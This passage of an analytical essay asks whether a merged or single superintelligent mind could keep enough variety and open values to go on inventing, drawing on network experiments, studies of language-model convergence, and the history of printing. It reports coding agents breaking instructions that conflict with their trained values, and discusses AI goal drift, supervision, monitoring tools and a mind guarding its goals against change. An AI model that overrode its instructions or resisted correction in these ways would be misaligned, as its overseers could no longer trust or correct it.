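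In 2007, David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated groups searching rugged landscapes, where better solutions are higher peaks. Agents looked for improvements and copied neighbours who were doing better. In a well-connected group, a good solution spread quickly, so everyone soon settled on the same peak and stopped exploring others. In a poorly connected group, it spread slowly, so some agents had time to find a higher peak. Well-connected groups therefore did better at first but worse in the long run.

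Winter Mason and Duncan Watts tested the idea on people in 2012 and found the opposite. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) describes the 2012 game, in which sixteen players searched a hidden two-dimensional landscape for 15 rounds. Each player chose a point on a map, learned its payoff and saw the choices and payoffs of three neighbours. Mason and Watts arranged these links in eight ways, so that the average number of steps between two players ranged from 2.20 to 3.87. In the data from 232 games, the average payoff was about 4.65 points lower for each extra step, a difference of nearly eight points between the best-connected network and the worst. With only eight networks to compare, however, the trend across them is not statistically significant by the usual standard.

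Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, designed a game more like invention. They asked 144 students, in groups of six, to develop a remedy for an imaginary virus. Players began with six ingredients and combined three at a time, which allowed 56 mixtures. Two of these mixtures each unlocked a new ingredient that opened its own path of further discoveries. After three discoveries on each path, the next advance required combining the two paths.

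After each of 72 trials, every player in half of the groups saw what the other five had made. Derex and Boyd divided each of the other groups into three pairs. For the first 36 trials, these players could see only their partner's work. After that, they took turns visiting another pair for three trials and then returning.

| Twelve groups of each kind | Finished path A | Finished path B | Finished both |
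| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected | 50% | 33% | 0% |
| Divided into pairs | 92% | 67% | 58% |

The fully connected groups did better early but then got stuck. When one player found a useful ingredient, others adopted it within two trials almost 70% of the time, so the whole group followed one path. These groups made their best remedy after only 35 trials on average. Every divided group that finished both paths went on to combine them. The experiment had only 24 groups, but if the two arrangements were equally good, a gap as wide as zero against seven would occur in fewer than one in 200 such experiments.

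Derex and Boyd attribute the conflict between their results and Mason and Watts's to the structure of the two games. On Mason and Watts's map, a player could jump to any point at any time, so a group stuck on a low peak could always reach a higher one with a single lucky guess. In the remedy game, players couldn't reach the later discoveries until someone had made the earlier ones, and going back to start the other path meant accepting low scores for a while. Technology often works this way. A bench vice combines a screw with a lever, so people had to develop both first.

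How people copy one another matters too. *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) reports simulations in which poorly connected groups did better than well-connected ones when members copied whoever had the best answer, but worse when members copied the most common answer. Lazer and Friedman's agents copied whoever had the best answer. Mason and Watts thought that their human players had copied only partially and with errors, which preserved enough variety for fast communication to help. Barkoczi and Galesic add that these players also explored more in well-connected networks, so being well connected did not by itself make a group settle too early.

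Connected minds can also share ways of finding answers, which are more useful than finished answers. When Einstein was stuck on special relativity, his friend Michele Besso reminded him of an idea of Ernst Mach's, and the next day Einstein told him the problem was solved. Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025) simulated this kind of help in *Copy or collaborate?*. Their sixteen agents had different skills, so they could see different possibilities from the same place on a landscape. Agents that copied moved to their best neighbour's position, while those that collaborated stayed where they were and learned what their neighbours' skills would reveal from there.

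When agents only copied, the best answer anyone found on a difficult landscape was worse than if they had all worked alone, and a line of agents did better than a fully connected group. The fully connected group did better than the line when agents only collaborated, but the weaker members still had worse answers because nobody adopted the best one. Akçakır and colleagues avoided this problem by having the agents collaborate first and copy later.

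Some experiments suggest that the disagreement is partly due to how success is measured. Mason and Watts compared average earnings, which rise whenever a good answer spreads. *Problem Complexity in Parallel Problem Solving* (2014) points out that their networks did not differ significantly in how often they found the best answer. In the data science competitions described in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, the less efficient networks produced a better top solution in every trial. In *Facts and Figuring* (2015), Shore, Bernstein and Lazer separated the search for facts from the search for explanations in networks of 16 people. Close-knit clusters led people to gather more varied facts but propose less varied theories. A merged mind might similarly become very well informed but have few ideas about what the information meant.

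Completely cutting people off from each other is no better, because small isolated groups tend to lose skills when the few people who have them die. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, a review of work on animals, people and machines, reports that the BaYaka, hunter-gatherers in central Africa, use 32 medicinal plants from one list, compared with nine for gorillas and six for chimpanzees. No one in the study knew all 32. The review suggests that living in scattered camps with occasional visits may help such knowledge accumulate, and that an intermediate number of connections may be best. In a simulation in *Cultural selection shapes network structure*, larger populations kept more skills, while more connected ones kept fewer but became better at them.

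A shared memory would change that trade-off. A pooled mind would never forget a medicinal plant when one healer died, so it could isolate its parts for longer than a human society can without losing knowledge, though it might not want to.

Nearly all of these tasks have a best answer that the experimenters fixed in advance, and once a group has found it, the group no longer needs variety. An open-ended process has no such answer, so these experiments may understate how much variety a mind would need to go on inventing. The remedy game comes closest to this kind of process, because each discovery created new possibilities, and full connection did the most harm in that game.

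### People and machines that share ideas

AI offers a test of a looser kind of joining, in which people keep their own minds but take many of their ideas from the same models. The best-known name for the fear that this would make everyone think alike comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Jiang and colleagues. They asked 25 language models, 50 times each, to write a metaphor about time. They report that the 1,250 answers formed two main clusters, in which time was a river or a weaver. The models seemed to have converged on the same ideas even though different companies had built them.

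Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and re-examined answers the original team had shared. They found one dominant image and many rare ones. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the new answers and weavers in 13.6%, but the models also described time as a sculptor, a pickpocket, a glacier and a calligrapher. In the original team's answers, rivers accounted for 90.2% and weaving for 3.3%. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

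Much of the variety came from five models that often replied with several metaphors. Among answers that committed to one, 85.1% chose the river. The full set of answers was as varied as a mixture of about six equally common images, but the committed answers were only as varied as a mixture of 1.86. So the correction concerns the format of the answers more than how concentrated they were.

The broader evidence for a hivemind has a different weakness. Jiang and colleagues used software to score how similar two texts are, and treated scores above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. Their baseline was answers to unrelated prompts, which typically score about 0.11. But two answers to the same prompt share a subject and a format even when their ideas have nothing in common. Schaeffer and colleagues found that such pairs typically score 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20% to 32% of them exceed 0.8. Pairs in the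 original data exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after the correction. Nobody collected answers from people for comparison, and many of them might also describe time as a river.

Schaeffer and colleagues made the answers more varied just by changing the prompt. A model can therefore produce many more ideas than it usually does. The same could be true of a merged mind that contained everyone's memories but nearly always recalled the most familiar one.

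He and colleagues had sixteen copies of an OpenAI model play Mason and Watts's game in the same eight networks. The copies could not talk beforehand, but in 7,677 of 7,680 cases their opening move was the centre of the map, so almost every group used its first round to learn the value of only one point.

The researchers then added one sentence to the prompt, telling each agent to choose its first point at random. This raised the average payoff by 9.44 points, more than three times the effect of any network arrangement on the AI agents. Groups came close to the best possible payoff in 62% to 76% of games with the instruction and 25% to 54% without it, depending on the difficulty of the landscape.

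But the agents soon bunched together. Those that started at random positions copied a neighbour's position 86% of the time, compared with 77% for those that started in the centre and 54% for people. By the last round, agents were on average two or three squares apart on a map 101 squares wide, while people were still about ten squares apart. These results come from one model with one style of prompt, and other models might behave differently.

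Converging was not always a mistake. He and colleagues also tested two conventional search programs, which estimated the shape of the landscape from the results so far. These converged just as tightly, yet came close to the best payoff in 91% to 99% of games. Copying was closely associated with high payoffs for these programs, but not for the language models. When a problem has one best answer, a group loses little by agreeing on it if it has explored alternatives first.

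*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) shows how a group that shares its beliefs with an AI could agree on something false. In its model, people and an AI learn from each other. The result depends on (N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂, where N is the number of agents and the two λs measure how much people and AI trust each other. When this value was 0.9, simulated groups moved towards the truth. When it was 1.1, all 15 groups settled on a false belief.

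The threshold makes sense if the quantity measures an echo. People tell the AI what they believe, the AI repeats it to them, and they take the repetition as further evidence. The echo fades if the quantity is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. A larger group would then be more prone to a growing echo, because it takes less trust to reach 1. With 101 agents, the quantity reaches 1 when trust in each direction is 0.1, and with a million and one agents, it does so when trust is only 0.001.

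A merger could join billions of people who trusted each other a great deal. Hearing the same belief repeated would mislead them only if they forgot where it came from and so counted the same evidence more than once. A pooled mind could avoid this by recording the origin of every piece of evidence and counting each piece once. Linked minds that exchanged conclusions without the reasons for them would be in more danger.

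There are also signs that AI has narrowed scientific research. Qianyue Hao and colleagues analysed tens of millions of papers for a 2026 study in *Nature*. They found that scientists who used AI published more papers and were cited more, but collectively studied a range of topics that was about 5% smaller. AI may have drawn them towards fields that already had plenty of data. The effect is modest, though, and nearly all of the papers were published before AI could do much research of its own.

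The best evidence on the other side is OpenAI's mathematics release of October 2026, in which a single model invented a great deal. Yet thousands of people with different interests had spent more than a century posing the problems and developing the methods that the model combined. Its success shows that one mind can make excellent use of variety that others have built up, but a mind that had absorbed everybody would have to produce that variety itself.

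### A world with one culture

The economist Robin Hanson thinks humanity is already losing an important kind of variety, even without merging minds. He argues that cultures evolve somewhat as species do, and that they stay healthy only if there are many of them and those with harmful habits shrink or disappear. For most of history, the world had a huge number of small peasant cultures, and famine, disease and war weakened those with harmful customs. Trade, travel and mass media have since joined them into a few very large cultures, and the elites of most countries now share much of the same culture. Wealth and peace have also made it easier for cultures with harmful customs to survive.

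Hanson distinguishes between things that can vary within a culture and things that its members have to share. Firms can try different machines, and customers will drive out the bad ones, so technology can improve even in a world with one culture. But if everyone holds the same deep norms and values, there is nothing to compare them with, and they can change in a harmful direction for a long time before anyone suffers the harm. Hanson calls this cultural drift, and sees falling birth rates as a sign of it.

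Birth rates are ambiguous evidence of a failure of selection, since contraception, housing costs and better opportunities for women can all help explain them. People can also notice that a custom is harmful and change it on purpose, which species can't do. A merged mind might be especially good at this because it could test a new custom in a simulation before adopting it, though it would have to judge the results by its existing values.

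Hanson's argument is awkward for both sides of the debate about merger. It suggests that a merged mind could keep its technology varied while its values were uniform, which is a problem for the reply from invention. But a monoculture that drifts is still changing, so losing variety need not stop historical change, and may only remove people's means of noticing that they had gone wrong.

He also expects the present monoculture to end eventually. Small, insular groups with high birth rates, such as the Amish, could grow until they replaced it. A merger would preserve that possibility only if it left out at least a few such groups.

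### What would keep a merged mind varied

Linked minds would keep separate memories, and these would be their main source of variety, because people who remember different things start a problem from different places. Fast communication could threaten that variety by turning them all into one fully connected group. They could reduce this risk by sharing methods and questions early and saving finished answers for later, as the best groups in Akçakır and colleagues' simulation did. Distance would also help, without any planning. If minds on Mars waited a month for a reply from Earth, they would have to try something of their own in the meantime.

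A pooled mind would have no separate memories, so its variety would depend on its streams of attention having different goals. If one cared about proofs and another about music, they would use the same memory for different purposes, and neither would have much reason to copy the other's latest success. Each could also apply everyone's skills to its own problem, the situation where dense connections worked best. If all the streams had the same goal, they would be more like the students in the fully connected groups, who could see the highest score and had every reason to pursue it.

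Such a mind could also have some streams finish their work before looking at the others' results, though that might be hard to enforce when everyone can read the same memory.

A single mind would have no separate memories or goals to rely on, so it would have to isolate parts of itself deliberately, for example by making copies, letting them work alone and then combining their results. Derex and Boyd's game shows why several copies would be better than one or two. Three of the twelve divided groups failed because all three of their pairs chose the same path. That is about what one would expect if each pair had tossed a coin, since three coins land the same way a quarter of the time.

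More pairs would have made this failure rarer. If eight pairs chose independently, there would be a 99% chance that at least one took each path. But copies of one mind would not choose independently. If each had a 95% chance of preferring the same path, it would take about ninety copies to reach the same 99%. If they agreed as often as He and colleagues' agents did about the centre of the map, it would take thousands.

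The mind could give its copies different starting points, as a one-sentence instruction did for those agents. This works well when somebody already knows the options. The researchers could tell an agent to pick a random square because they had drawn the map. A mind could vary its copies' training, their surroundings or the order in which they learned things, but only in ways it had thought of. To get other kinds of variety, it would have to leave the copies alone long enough to become different in ways it had not planned.

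Time apart could change what the copies wanted as well as what they knew. A mind that feared this could keep the separations short, or delete the copies and read only their notes, but it would get less of the variety it had separated them for. Giving the copies different goals from the start would probably produce the greatest variety, but a mind determined to protect its own goals would have the most reason to avoid doing so.

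## Whether new inventions would change values and power

A merged mind could keep plenty of variety but use all of it to find better ways to pursue the same goals. The reply from invention therefore depends most on the claim that new inventions would change values and power as well as tools.

### New machines under the same rulers

In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill imagines that Stalin had uploaded his mind in the 1950s and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Suppose this regime also excelled at science and music. Ten thousand years later, it might have cities on the moons of Saturn, a cure for every disease and music that no human could follow, while copies of Stalin still ruled. Its citizens might not mind, since MacAskill thinks people living under a dictator with AGI would probably support him because someone would have designed them to. The dictator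 would then not need to spy on them.

A merged mind devoted to its members' survival could end up in a gentler version of this world, judging every new machine or poem by whether it made the members safer or more content.

Such a closed society might still go on inventing, even though democracies innovate more than autocracies. In *Does democracy cause innovation?*, Gao, Zang and colleagues (2017) used data from around the world to test whether democracy causes the difference, an idea they called the Popper hypothesis, and found no support for it. In *Connecting the dots between democracy and innovation*, Yoon, Boudreaux and Kim (2024) describe the earlier results as mixed and find an indirect benefit, which comes mainly from the way democracies process information. A merged mind might process information very well without being democratic.

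Invention can also help rulers keep power, and their spending on control can lead to more invention. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2021) studied facial recognition in China. After local unrest, the authorities bought more of the technology, and the purchases reduced later unrest. The firms that won the contracts then innovated more, for ordinary customers as well as for the state. According to MIT News, they produced about 49% more software products in the two years after a contract than before. The study covers one technology over roughly a decade, in a country with strong rivals abroad and competing firms at home, so it can't show that the arrangement would last.

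### How technology has changed values

History also supports the reply. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of farming, which led larger groups of people to live close together. This favoured political systems with more levels of authority, which probably made people more willing to accept hierarchy. We can't be certain of this last effect because nobody recorded what people believed before farming.

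Farming would have done this mainly by giving some groups an advantage. A village that accepted a chief could organise a bigger harvest or a bigger army than one that didn't, so it would grow faster, and its neighbours would either lose land to it or copy it. Hierarchy could spread this way even if nobody was persuaded that it was better than equality. Even a small advantage is enough if it lasts. If two groups start out the same size and one grows 1% faster each year, it will be more than seven times as large as the other after two centuries.

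Technology can also make certain ideas easier to spread, and the best evidence comes from the printing press. Together with cheaper paper and better ink, it cut the price of books by about 85%. The 30 publications Martin Luther wrote between 1517 and 1520 sold more than 300,000 copies.

Historians have long disagreed about whether the press helped cause the Reformation or merely spread to the same places. A city with many educated people might have welcomed both printers and Protestant preachers. Rubin (2012), in *Printing and Protestants*, addressed this problem by using each city's distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg invented his press. Printing spread outwards from Mainz in rough circles, and living far from Mainz should not in itself have made anyone less Protestant. So if cities closer to Mainz were more likely both to have a press and to convert, the press was probably part of the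 reason.

Rubin estimates that having a press by 1500 made a city 52 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1530. The effect fell to 44 points by 1560 and 29 points by 1600. He thinks printing mattered most when the new ideas were first spreading, and that politics and other factors did more to decide whether they lasted. The estimates would be too high if being near Mainz encouraged conversion in some other way, such as by putting a city within easy reach of Luther's followers. The historians Pettegree and Hall also warn against assuming that what happened in Germany happened elsewhere.

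### What a dominant power could absorb

Finnveden and colleagues accept both examples, but argue that technology changes values this way only when the competing groups start out roughly equal. If one coalition already dominates the world and can make as many loyal AIs as it likes, they find it implausible that an invention would favour a weak group's values enough for that group to win.

Size alone would not guarantee that a dominant power stayed dominant. Suppose a faction holds a thousandth of the world's resources, and an invention that suits its values lets it grow 10% faster each year than everybody else. It would catch up in about 73 years. To prevent this, the dominant power would have to notice the faction's growth and either stop it or adopt the invention itself, though it would have decades to do so.

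Adopting the invention would also be less risky than it was for human societies. Finnveden and colleagues expect values to constrain what an AI does much less than what people do. Early farming may have needed people willing to obey chiefs. An AI loyal to convinced egalitarians could organise their harvest just as well, so they could have the grain without coming to believe in hierarchy.

They are less sure about cybersecurity. In a world with one centre of power, a single attack might do damage everywhere, which would be much harder in a world with many centres. This is a serious concern for a pooled or single mind, because one flaw could run through all of it. A small group of outsiders, or one disloyal part of the mind, might then use an invention to change who holds power, despite having far fewer resources.

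The argument that equal rivals are needed is also less convincing when technology spreads ideas, because ideas can defeat a dominant power by converting the people who work for it. The early Protestants did not have to match the Catholic Church in wealth or soldiers. Most of the preachers who spread the Reformation already held posts in the Church and spoke from its pulpits, and the Church was among the printers' biggest early customers.

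Finnveden and colleagues would prevent this by replacing those workers with AIs whose goals don't change. The beliefs of the rest of the population would then hardly matter. They allow for two exceptions. Some AIs might stay loyal only if they never encountered certain arguments, so the rulers would have to keep people from spreading those arguments or even thinking of them. The rulers might also rely on an older kind of AI because its goals were more stable, and would then have to stop anyone from building a better kind. In both cases, the rulers could stay in power only by limiting what people invented.

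The Ottoman Empire is the best-known example of a state that seems to have picked its inventions this way. Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010), in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, point out that it adopted gunpowder weapons quickly but waited almost three centuries, until 1729, to approve printing in Ottoman Turkish. They argue that the sultans relied on religious authorities to persuade people that the sultans' rule was legitimate, which made taxes easier to collect. Guns strengthened the army, which also supported the sultan, while cheap books threatened the religious authorities' standing.

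In their model, a new technology raises a society's output but may reduce the share of it that the ruler can collect. If the technology multiplies output by θ, the ruler's revenue is proportional to θ × e^(γθ), where γ measures the technology's effect on his legitimacy and is negative if it weakens it. The table gives illustrative figures for an invention that could triple output, with γ = −0.5 and a ruler who initially collects 30% of output.

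| Use of the invention | Total output | Ruler's share | Ruler's revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| Restricted | 200 | 18.2% | 36.4 |
| Unrestricted | 300 | 11% | 33.1 |

This ruler allows some uses and forbids the rest, although his subjects would be better off with all of them. If the invention did more harm to his legitimacy, with γ below −1, he would do best to ban it. If γ were above −1/3, he would allow every use.

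Historians dispute whether the Ottoman sultans banned printing. Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023) quotes Kathryn Schwartz, who argues that the surviving sources do not support the story, and that it came from European scholars looking for reasons why the Ottomans did not print. If she is right, the empire is a poor example of deliberate selection. The delay in adopting print still seems to have done harm. Broadstreet's *Ottoman Governance and Development* argues that the delay was a key part of how Ottoman rule held back education and skills in Central and Eastern Europe.

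A single mind has no taxpayers, but it could face a similar choice whenever an invention would both make it more capable and weaken its commitment to its original goal. Coşgel and colleagues argue that the Ottomans approved printing after the sultans had found other supporters who could make their rule legitimate. A single mind would have no other supporters to turn to, so it would have even less reason than a sultan to allow the invention.

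### Change through learning

If no rival can force a mind to change, the reply works only if the mind's goals can change from inside. Finnveden and colleagues list four common reasons why people's values change: physical conditions such as hunger, ageing, pressure from others, and new information or arguments. A single mind that ran as software could escape the first three, but not new information if it wanted to keep inventing.

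New information can alter goals when a mind has no separate place to keep them. Suppose one part of a merged mind looks after the hardware. It learns that slow repairs lead to failures, so it comes to value speed, and after many years it prefers fast repairs even when they put members at risk. Each step is a sensible response to experience, and the stored statement of the mind's goal never changes.

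AI agents already do something a little like this. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) describes tests in which three models worked on software under instructions that conflicted with some other value. The agents readily broke instructions that went against values they held strongly, such as security and privacy, but were much less likely to break instructions to uphold those values. They broke more instructions as a session went on, particularly under pressure.

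These agents were drifting back towards what their training had taught them. If a merger imposed a new goal on minds made from people, the merged mind might likewise drift back towards what its members had cared about before they joined. That would change its goals, but it would hardly be the kind of discovery the reply describes. The tests also cover only single sessions of work, so they reveal little about a mind that learns for centuries.

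The main remedy, restarting minds from a saved state and having less experienced copies supervise the rest, would greatly reduce invention. If a field takes ten years to master and the mind restarts its researchers every five, none of them will master it. They could leave notes for their successors, but much of what an expert knows is hard to write down. The supervisors would also find the most original ideas the hardest to approve, because a proposal they don't understand could be either a breakthrough or a sign of drift.

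Improving the mind itself would be harder still. Finnveden and colleagues note that an institution that never upgraded its AI would never have to test a system more capable than its testers. One that wanted upgrades could make them slowly, in small steps, with many testers checking each slightly stronger system.

They also suggest a remedy that would restrict thought much less. Supervisors could use tools that read a mind's internal workings to watch for large changes in its goals, without looking at the reasoning behind those changes. A researcher could then think about anything, as long as its goals stayed the same. But the supervisors would have to know which parts of the mind hold its goals. That is difficult because the goals may be spread through everything the mind knows, which is also why learning can change them.

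### New concepts and moral arguments

A goal can also become unclear without changing. If a merged mind aimed to keep its members alive, it would be unclear what counted as their survival once their memories had mixed. Doctors faced a similar problem in the middle of the twentieth century. Until then, they could treat a person as dead when the heart and breathing had stopped for good, but ventilators began to keep hearts beating in patients whose brains had permanently stopped working. People still valued life as they had before, but doctors and lawmakers had to decide whether these patients were alive, and their decision determined when surgeons could take organs for transplant.

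*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that this will happen to any fixed set of values in an AI, partly because of what the AI itself does. For example, when AI writes code that other AIs run, "safety" has to cover situations that nobody had in mind when the system was trained to value it. The words used to express the value then come to mean something else. The paper distinguishes this from an ordinary change in the data, which engineers can in principle detect and correct by retraining.

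Finnveden and colleagues call this problem especially difficult. A restored copy of the original mind could rule on the unclear case, but a mind saved before ventilators existed would have formed no opinion about them. If several copies were briefed differently and still disagreed, a cautious institution would choose a safe option that was not the best and avoid the subject afterward, so any invention that depended on the answer would go unused.

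The reply is strongest in this case, because copying can protect a goal from errors but can't settle a new question that the original goal didn't answer. Two merged minds that began with identical goals might decide differently on what counts as a living member, and a thousand years later might have very different populations. Even someone who had watched millions of similar minds could not have known in advance what each would decide. By Finnveden and colleagues' definition, that part of the future would not have been locked in.

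The openness might not last, though. Once a mind has decided a question, it can store the decision and protect it like any other goal. The future would stay open only if new concepts kept raising important questions that earlier decisions did not settle, and many of the new questions would be trivial.

Moral argument could change a goal more directly, by convincing the mind that it had been wrong. A mind that feared this could avoid troublesome arguments or give up philosophy. Finnveden and colleagues think that purely technological progress is unlikely to change values, so it might seem that the mind could do this and still invent nearly as much.

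Refusing to consider a question could limit a merged mind's research more if it wanted to understand minds. Suppose it refused to consider whether the copies it deletes can suffer. It would have to avoid much of the science of consciousness, including whatever that might teach it about repairing damaged members. It could still research engines or prime numbers. The inventions it gave up would tend to be the ones most likely to change what it wanted.

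In his review of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, Hanson doubts that expert deliberation has been a large force in past changes in values. If he is right, a mind that allowed every moral argument might still keep its goals, because arguments seldom change anyone's values.

### Whether an immortal mind keeps its values

In that 2022 review, Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson mainly objects that a mind could live forever without keeping the same values. He points out that firms, clubs, cities and nations are roughly immortal, yet their values often change greatly. People also change their values during their lives. Software doesn't die, yet its values often change and it "consistently rots".

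Firms are the least convincing of these examples for a single mind. Their founders leave, new employees arrive with other ideas, and customers go elsewhere. One reader of the review added that firms lose or dilute the secrets that made them successful. A single mind would have no staff turnover or customers. These examples do apply to linked minds, and to a pooled mind if new members kept joining.

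Software is a better test because error correction protects it so well. A copy of a program from 1990 can match the original bit for bit and still be useless, because the computers and other programs it relied on are gone or because people now want something different. Programmers have to change old software to keep it useful. So what Hanson calls rot is mostly not a failure of copying, and more backup copies would not prevent it.

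A merged mind could avoid the choice by preserving the conditions in which its original self made sense, and consulting that self there. People do something similar when they play video games from the 1980s by running a program that imitates the old machine. But the merged mind could then build only what its original self could understand and control, which would rule out many inventions.

Individual people are Hanson's strongest example. People come to want different things over their lives, even though nobody replaces them. Some of this change comes from hunger, hormones and age, which software could leave out, but some comes from learning, which it could not. Hanson also says there are many good reasons to doubt that an AGI would have "value modularity", meaning goals kept separate from the rest of its thinking. If it did, error correction would almost completely answer his argument, but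 otherwise the mind would need the more demanding remedies.

Merging with people would not prevent an AI's values from changing. Hanson (2025) argues in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* that we should expect values to change in any descendants shaped by training or selection, not only in AIs, and that culture makes human desires nearly as easy to reshape as an AI's. He also doubts that calendar time matters much compared with the events those descendants experience, so minds that thought faster might change sooner.

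### One goal or many

Most of the futures considered so far give a single mind a single goal. Francis Heylighen, a researcher in Brussels who wrote *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that no evolved intelligence has just one. In his account, natural selection gave animals many separate mechanisms that each act in its place. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. Pain, thirst, fear and curiosity work in a similar way, as do habits, beliefs and social norms in people. Nothing combines these mechanisms into a single score. A hungry person eats freely, a less hungry one remembers wanting to lose weight, and fear at the sound of a cracking twig can override both the hunger and the wish to lose weight.

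Heylighen thinks this inconsistency is useful, because each value keeps the others from going too far. If engineers forced a mind to maximize one measure, it would look for loopholes, as scientists do when universities judge them by how many papers they publish. It would also ignore any line of thought that did not obviously serve the measure, and so become less creative, even at pursuing its one goal. If so, giving a merged mind a single fixed goal could damage its ability to invent.

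His deepest objection is that no mind has the computing power to work through every possibility and see which best serves its goal. A chess player has about 30 possible moves on each of about 60 turns, which makes roughly 4 × 10^88 possible games, more than there are particles in the universe. The real world offers far more possibilities. Living things manage because they use their many values to judge what is worth paying attention to.

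But chess programs do have a single goal, and they play extremely well by using rules of thumb or learned judgement to ignore nearly all possible games. A mind with one final goal could likewise avoid the impossible task of considering everything, although Heylighen would reply that judgement learned for chess works only in chess.

His account of evolution suggests a different problem for such a mind, which is that rules of thumb can become goals. Sweetness was once mainly a sign of nourishing food, but people now enjoy sweeteners that contain almost no energy. A merged mind that wanted only to keep its members alive would need parts that cared about spare hardware, accurate maps of the sky and good relations among the members. Over time, some of those parts might come to want these things for their own sake, so a mind that began with one goal could end up with several. Inventions would then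 give those parts new ways to get what they wanted, as sweeteners did for people.

Many values can persist together, as hunger, fear and affection have for as long as there have been people. A mind could lock in a hundred values as firmly as one, using the same remedies to protect them, but it could not easily lock in the balance between them. When an invention makes one value easy to satisfy, as modern farming did with hunger in rich countries, the others get more attention. Inventions would therefore be more likely to change how a mind lived if it had many values, even if those values stayed the same.

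### Linked, pooled and single minds

Linked minds would be the most like human societies. They could form groups of similar strength, so an invention could favour one group's values over another's. Fast communication would also carry new ideas further than the printing press did. Heylighen expects people and AI to form a "Global Brain", a worldwide network whose members make up for one another's limitations. He adds that they will cooperate better the more closely their values align, but closer alignment would also leave less of the variety he considers essential.

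Linking minds might change their values more at the moment of linking than afterwards. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), language models played characters whose starting values came from a survey of real people. The characters' values moved little after their first two conversations. By the stricter of two measures, 1.9% of them drifted when GPT-4o played the parts and 6.4% when a small Gemma model did. Yet the mix of values in the whole simulated population ended up distorted. The same could happen to linked minds, and if their values then stayed stable, the distortion would last. But the distortion may come from how language models play characters, in which case it would not affect real people who linked their minds.

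A shared AI adviser could slow change among linked minds even if nobody dominated them. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) modelled populations whose norms evolve while their members use AI often. They warn of value lock-in when the AI's values do not adapt. If every linked mind asked the same AI what to make of each new invention, and the AI answered by the standards of the year it was trained, the minds might keep applying those standards long after they would otherwise have dropped them.

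In a pooled mind, much would depend on how the streams of attention divided the computing power. Suppose two streams with different goals start with equal shares, and each round's shares depend on how useful the streams were in the round before. If an invention makes one of them 10% more useful in every round, it will have about 91% of the computing power after 24 rounds. The balance of values in the mind would have changed, as farming may have changed it among villages, even though neither stream's goals had changed. Fixed shares would prevent this, but the mind would get less benefit from its inventions.

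A pooled mind would also spread a persuasive idea to all its streams at once, perhaps in a few seconds rather than the decades the Reformation took. But the streams that wanted to reject the idea would hear of it just as early, and could look for its weaknesses before anyone acted on it.

A single mind with no rival groups inside it could change its values only through learning, new concepts or argument. It could work on stars, engines and geometry for a very long time with little risk to its goals. Most of the risk would come from inventions that changed how it thought or what it understood a person to be.

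A merged mind might want a second opinion before using new inventions. Fukuyama thinks social change needs new generations, and MacAskill similarly wonders whether moral progress needs new minds that form their own views. A single mind could create such minds, teach them everything it knew except what to value, and see what they concluded. But it could dismiss any conclusion it disliked unless it gave them a vote, and then it would no longer be a single mind.

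## What must stay fixed for the rest to stay open

A single mind that gave newly created minds a vote would also have to stop itself from taking the vote away. Their right to vote would stay fixed so that other things could still change. Anyone who wants the future to stay open after a merger has to decide what to keep fixed, and that depends on why openness is worth having.

### Openness to improvement

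MacAskill wants values to stay open because he thinks we are still very far from the moral truth. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that if the Nazis had won the war, people would now be praising the moral progress that followed. He concludes that we shouldn't lock in today's Western values, however right they seem to us. *The Long (Self-)Correction* is more pessimistic, describing people as too flawed to build extremely powerful technologies yet, partly because they are bad at philosophy and don't realise how bad. It says the long process of fixing these flaws may fail. If people merged before fixing them, the resulting mind would start with their mistakes, and nobody outside it could point them out.

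This is an argument for being able to correct mistakes, which change alone doesn't guarantee. A country that abolishes slavery and one that brings it back are both changing. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* counts as existential catastrophes both a future where a totalitarian regime rules the world and never falls, and one where evolution wears away everything of value. History would continue in the second, because rivals could go on fighting and inventing for millions of years while whatever grew fastest took over. In a passage Hanson quotes on Overcoming Bias, MacAskill points out that a society isn't morally better because it has more children or a faster-growing economy. Drift without competition is no safer, since nothing steers it towards better values.

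Some people care less about this distinction. A comment in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* attributes Hanson's disagreement with MacAskill to a difference in values, since Hanson doesn't aim for a future that is good by anything like present human standards. Someone with that view might worry that a merged mind would stop changing, but would worry much less about what it changed into.

Most people would also want a few things never to change. Finnveden and colleagues suggest it might be good to make some basic human rights permanent. A permanent ban on weapons that could end civilisation closes off a few futures but protects all the others, because a society can't learn from a mistake that destroys it. Some rights work in a similar way, because if a majority abolished free speech, the next majority might never hear why that was wrong.

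### The lock-in paradox

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill calls this problem the lock-in paradox, because people have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent values from being locked in completely. He argues that if nobody fixed anything, cultural evolution would decide the outcome. The ideologies that produced the most military power and the most determined efforts to eliminate competitors would suppress the rest. One set of values would then prevail everywhere, although nobody had agreed to it.

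The rules he has in mind include protection for certain kinds of free speech, fairly free migration and strong discouragement of lying by people in political office. He also considers international limits on any one country's population. Rules like these could leave a great deal open.

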